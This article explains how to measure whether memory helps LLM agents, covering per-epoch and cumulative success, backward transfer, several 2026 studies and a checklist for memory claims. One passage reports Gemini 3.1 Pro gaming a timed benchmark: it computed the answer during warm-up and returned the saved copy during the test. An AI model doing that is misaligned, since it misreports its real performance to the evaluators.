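Many experiments run the agent through the same tasks several times, and each pass is called an epoch. Success per epoch is the share of tasks the agent solves in one pass. Cumulative success is the share it has solved at least once so far. Suppose two agents each make three passes through ten tasks:

| Agent | Solved in pass 1 | Solved in pass 2 | Solved in pass 3 | Success per epoch (%) | Cumulative success (%) |
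|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | tasks 1–6 | tasks 1–6 | tasks 1–6 | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60 |
| B | tasks 1–5 | tasks 4–8 | tasks 6–10 | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 80, 100 |

A leads in every pass, yet B finishes with a perfect cumulative score. B has not become more reliable, and by the third pass it fails all five tasks it solved in the first. An agent with no memory that solves each task half the time would on average reach 87.5% cumulative success after three passes and 99.9% after ten. Cumulative success can suit a search for difficult proofs, where one correct answer is enough, but the manager of the billing service should look at success per epoch.

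### Backward transfer and forgetting

Neither measure shows whether learning new work damages old skills. Backward transfer does, by testing the agent on an earlier kind of task again after it has learned later ones. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, calculate it as a relative change:

backward transfer = (score after learning everything − score just after learning this kind of task) / score just after learning this kind of task

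A negative backward transfer means forgetting. In one example, an agent using GPT-4o-mini and the Synapse method scored 77.08% on a set of simple web tasks just after learning them, and 75.00% after learning one more set. Its backward transfer was (75.00 − 77.08) / 77.08 = −2.7%. With 48 test tasks, this is the difference between solving 37 and 36.

Their own system, LifeMem, groups trajectories by the steps they follow, even when they come from different environments. A model then writes a general skill for each group, and splits a group that becomes too large and varied. For a new task, the agent receives similar trajectories from the same environment and the skills of the groups they belong to. The researchers ran it through ten environments, one after another, with more than 12,000 training trajectories. This is the average backward transfer:

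| Model | Synapse (%) | ExpeL (%) | AutoSkill (%) | LifeMem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.0 | +3.1 | −8.5 | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | −0.6 | −0.3 | −9.1 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.2 | −1.2 | −6.2 | +6.7 |

LifeMem was the only method with positive backward transfer for all three models. It also had the highest average score for each model after learning everything. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, it averaged 44.1%, compared with 28.8% without memory.

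But backward transfer compares an agent only with its own earlier performance. On web browsing, LifeMem with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a backward transfer of +3.3% but scored 34.1%, while the same model without memory scored 48.1%. Later learning didn't lower performance there, but the memory had already done so. The experiment also doesn't show agents learning from their own past, since the trajectories came from existing datasets or from runs by GPT-4.1.

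*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks a single task, the probe, instead of retesting every earlier task. The agent tries the probe with an empty memory, works through five tasks chosen to help with it, and tries the probe again. It then works through 100 more tasks, retrying the probe after every 6 to 12. To find out which tasks help or hurt which others, the researchers gave three models one task as a worked example before another and measured the change in score.

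Forward transfer is the average later probe score minus the first one. Forgetting measures how far later scores fall below the second score, and backward transfer measures how far they rise above it. In one test on code-writing tasks, most of the 100 later tasks were harmful. Plain embedding search had a forward transfer of 5.1 points, a backward transfer of 3.1 and forgetting of 18.1. Together these imply that the five helpful tasks raised the probe score by about 20 points and the later tasks lowered it by about 15, whereas forward transfer alone would have suggested a modest gain.

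Chance also affects forgetting and backward transfer. If a program scored single attempts and the agent solved the probe half the time at random, both measures would come out at 25 points even though the agent had learned and lost nothing. Using the difference between them, or averaging several attempts first, is safer.

Over whole sequences of code-writing tasks, four of the eight memory systems scored below the same model without memory, both when most earlier tasks were helpful and when most were harmful. AutoSkill did best on these sequences, scoring 73.9% when most earlier tasks were helpful, compared with 70.2% for the model without memory. On tasks that required tools, AutoSkill scored slightly below the model without memory.

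### A test on AI research tasks

Benchmarks so far consist mostly of short tasks. In *Beyond Final Scores* (August 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues tested seven models on 36 tasks that each allowed 2 to 12 hours. The agent improves a program or training procedure, and a verifier scores the result from 0 to 1 relative to the starting version and an expert's solution.

In the first experiment, the researchers stopped each run about halfway and continued it in two ways. One copy of the agent kept its memory, and the other started from the same code without the notes, conversation or code comments. The researchers compared the next version each produced. Memory raised the scores of six of the seven models, by 0.036 (Claude Opus 4.7) to 0.145 (LongCat-2.0), and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's by 0.013.

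Both copies began with identical code, so this is an unusually clean comparison. Without its memory, GPT-5.5 returned to a sorting method it had already found to be slow. But memory misled DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It had tried a strong algorithm once, measured it as slow and given it up. The copy without memory tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the copy with memory.

The second experiment tested whether experience transfers to different tasks. Each model wrote a file of lessons from its best run on one of four source tasks, then made three new attempts at each of 19 other tasks with the lessons available. This is the average change in score compared with three attempts without lessons:

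| Model | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |
| LongCat-2.0 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

GPT-5.5 gained more on its average than on its best run, so the lessons mainly made good results more common. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain has a similar explanation. Its lessons stressed checking constraints and undoing bad changes, and its zero-scoring runs fell from 13 of 57 to none. Someone who can make several attempts and keep the best would care more about the right-hand column, and the billing manager more about the left.

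Gemini 3.1 Pro's results include a false gain of 0.620 in its best score on a task about speeding up a hash function. The model computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the saved copy during the timed test. If the true gain on that task was zero, the model's average change for the best of three runs was about −0.03.

Li and colleagues also compared the lessons with the raw workspace of the source task for Opus, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. Lessons raised the average of three runs by 0.035 and the best run by 0.042, while the workspace lowered these by 0.007 and 0.009. This agrees with the earlier finding that distilled lessons transfer better when tasks differ. However, the agent received only the workspace's location and a list of its files, and had to decide what to open, so the result doesn't show that trajectories in the prompt would fail. Lessons also worked best for the model that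 wrote them. GLM-5.2 lost its gain when it used LongCat-2.0's lessons instead of its own.

The design probably exaggerates the gains a little. The researchers dropped any task on which some model averaged 0.95 without lessons, then used the same runs as the baseline. This tends to remove tasks on which a model was lucky, leaving baseline scores that are too low, so new runs would look slightly better even if the lessons were useless. Rerunning the baseline after choosing the tasks would have avoided this.

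### A checklist for claims that memory helps

1. Does the result hold when the tasks come in a different order? Yang and colleagues ran the same LifelongAgentBench tasks in two orders and got different rankings of the agents. In two of the environments used by Wei and colleagues, an agent that retrieved similar records averaged 57% when tasks went from easy to hard and 69% when they went from hard to easy. Shuffling the tasks lowered LifeMem's score with GPT-4o-mini from 44.1% to 39.6% and cut its lead over ExpeL from 2.3 points to 0.3. A good test uses several random orders, plus the order in which the work would really arrive.

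2. Is the gain larger than the variation between runs? With 100 test tasks and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 7 points. Each repeat should also rebuild the memory from nothing, so that the effect of early luck shows up in the results.

3. Could the answers have leaked from the stored tasks into the test? A record of the test task itself may contain the solution, and a record of a near copy almost does. Wei and colleagues found that memory helped more in datasets whose tasks resembled each other, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. That is a real benefit if the agent's future work will be just as repetitive, but a misleading one otherwise. Researchers can report success separately for test tasks with and without a close match in memory. They should also state what feedback the agent received, because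 a live agent often doesn't learn whether it succeeded.

4. How many tokens did each system use? In *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, a graph memory called Graphiti clearly won a test on 81 scientific papers, but it put up to 2.6 million characters in the prompt for each question. With every system limited to about 30,000 characters, its score was 5.27 out of 10, and simple embedding search scored 7.25. The count should include the model calls that write and reorganise the memory, which don't appear in the prompt.

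5. How strong is the model? LifeMem raised the average score of GPT-4o-mini by 15 points, but that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which did much better without memory, by only 7. A model can also be too weak to show any difference. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), researchers reran MemoryArena's travel planning with Qwen3-8B, and every memory method earned between 2.6% and 4.0% even with partial credit. With GPT-5.1-mini, He and colleagues had measured between 0% and 52% on the same tasks. A designer should therefore run the test with the model the agent will use, and repeat it after each upgrade, since a memory that helped the old model may only add cost to the new one.
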